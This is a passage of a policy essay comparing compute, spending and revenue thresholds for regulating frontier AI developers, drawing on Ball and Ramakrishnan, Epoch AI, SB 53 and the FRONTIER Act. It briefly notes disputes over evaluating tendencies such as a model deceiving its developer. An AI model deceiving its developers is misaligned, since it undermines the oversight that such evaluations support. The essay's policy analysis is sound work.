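Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. Epoch AI and its co-writers agree, and suggest pairing it with automated benchmarks and expert testing. This pairing fixes the mismatch between the number of operations and the danger for any model that reaches the tests.

If crossing the threshold triggers only a test, and the full duties apply only to models that prove dangerous, the threshold can be lower because crossing it costs a developer less. Suppose 30 models a year exceed 10^25 operations and 150 exceed 10^24, and that the full duties cost $2 million per model while a test costs $100,000. Applying the full duties to every model above 10^25 costs $60 million and leaves the 120 models between the two thresholds unexamined. Testing all 150 costs $15 million, and if ten prove dangerous, their full duties add $20 million. A regulator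 could use some of the $25 million difference to test popular models below the lower threshold as well. Without those tests, this approach would miss a capable student model trained with very little compute.

This benefit depends on the test detecting what the model can do. Epoch AI and its co-writers give the example of Claude Code, which combines Anthropic's Claude model with programming tools and does far more than the model can alone. A tester who leaves out the tools, or allows too little computation for each answer, will underestimate the danger.

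Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties bring a company under a law, the company has reason not to look for them, and the public still relies heavily on these companies to investigate their own models. This is a strong objection to a law that applies only after a developer reports a dangerous result. It is weaker if the company must already test because its model crossed a compute threshold, and an outsider runs or checks the tests.

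Testing also comes late. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training. Rules that require developers to protect the model from theft at that stage therefore still have to rely on planned compute. People also disagree about which results should count as dangerous, especially in tests for tendencies such as deceiving the developer.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

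Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

Such a rule would treat OpenAI the same way whether it trained GPT-5 with more or less compute than GPT-4.5. The failed experiments and algorithm research that the EU's guidelines leave out of a model's compute total would count as spending. The law would also not have to define what counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities it had found, instead of reporting on each release.

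Some dangers arise from the company rather than any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a foreign government stealing a training secret and an employee sabotaging safety systems. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous one that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker one that has it. Neither might be very dangerous alone, and only a rule about the company would cover them together.

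A company can avoid a spending threshold by doing less research, which lowers the hazard, or by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. This is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for two independent companies that share the work.

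Deciding what counts as spending also takes judgement. The test in Ball and Ramakrishnan's text depends partly on whether a company aims for reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company developing software for one industry could dispute for years whether it does. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so money spent on safety also moves a company towards the threshold.

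Lawmakers have mostly preferred revenue, which is easier to audit but less closely tied to the hazard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups, and the final law uses $500 million. New York replaced its $100 million test of computing costs with a $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster reports. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also has a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

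A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train very capable models before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both revenue and AI spending, and a developer must meet both. A "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and a "very large" one needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The lower tier's annual average spending threshold is about a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not qualify for either tier.

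These laws and bills also apply their company test only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed replacing the compute test with a spending test, but lawmakers have added company size as a second condition, which can only exempt more developers. A company that spent $20 billion on research and kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would fall entirely outside the FRONTIER Act. If the act joined its two tests with "or" instead of "and", it would cover that company because of its spending alone, much as the clause deleted from SB 1047 would have covered an efficient model.

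Spending is a better indicator than compute of the danger from the most advanced models, because the companies that spend the most are the most likely to build them, whichever method they use. Spending works less well as an indicator for an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level. After three years of sixfold yearly gains, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model with about $115,000 of chips, which is too little for any spending threshold meant for large companies to cover.

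Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this gap. If only a few companies behind the frontier could build such models, a separate rule might cover them. If many people could, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use the models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident in heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI.
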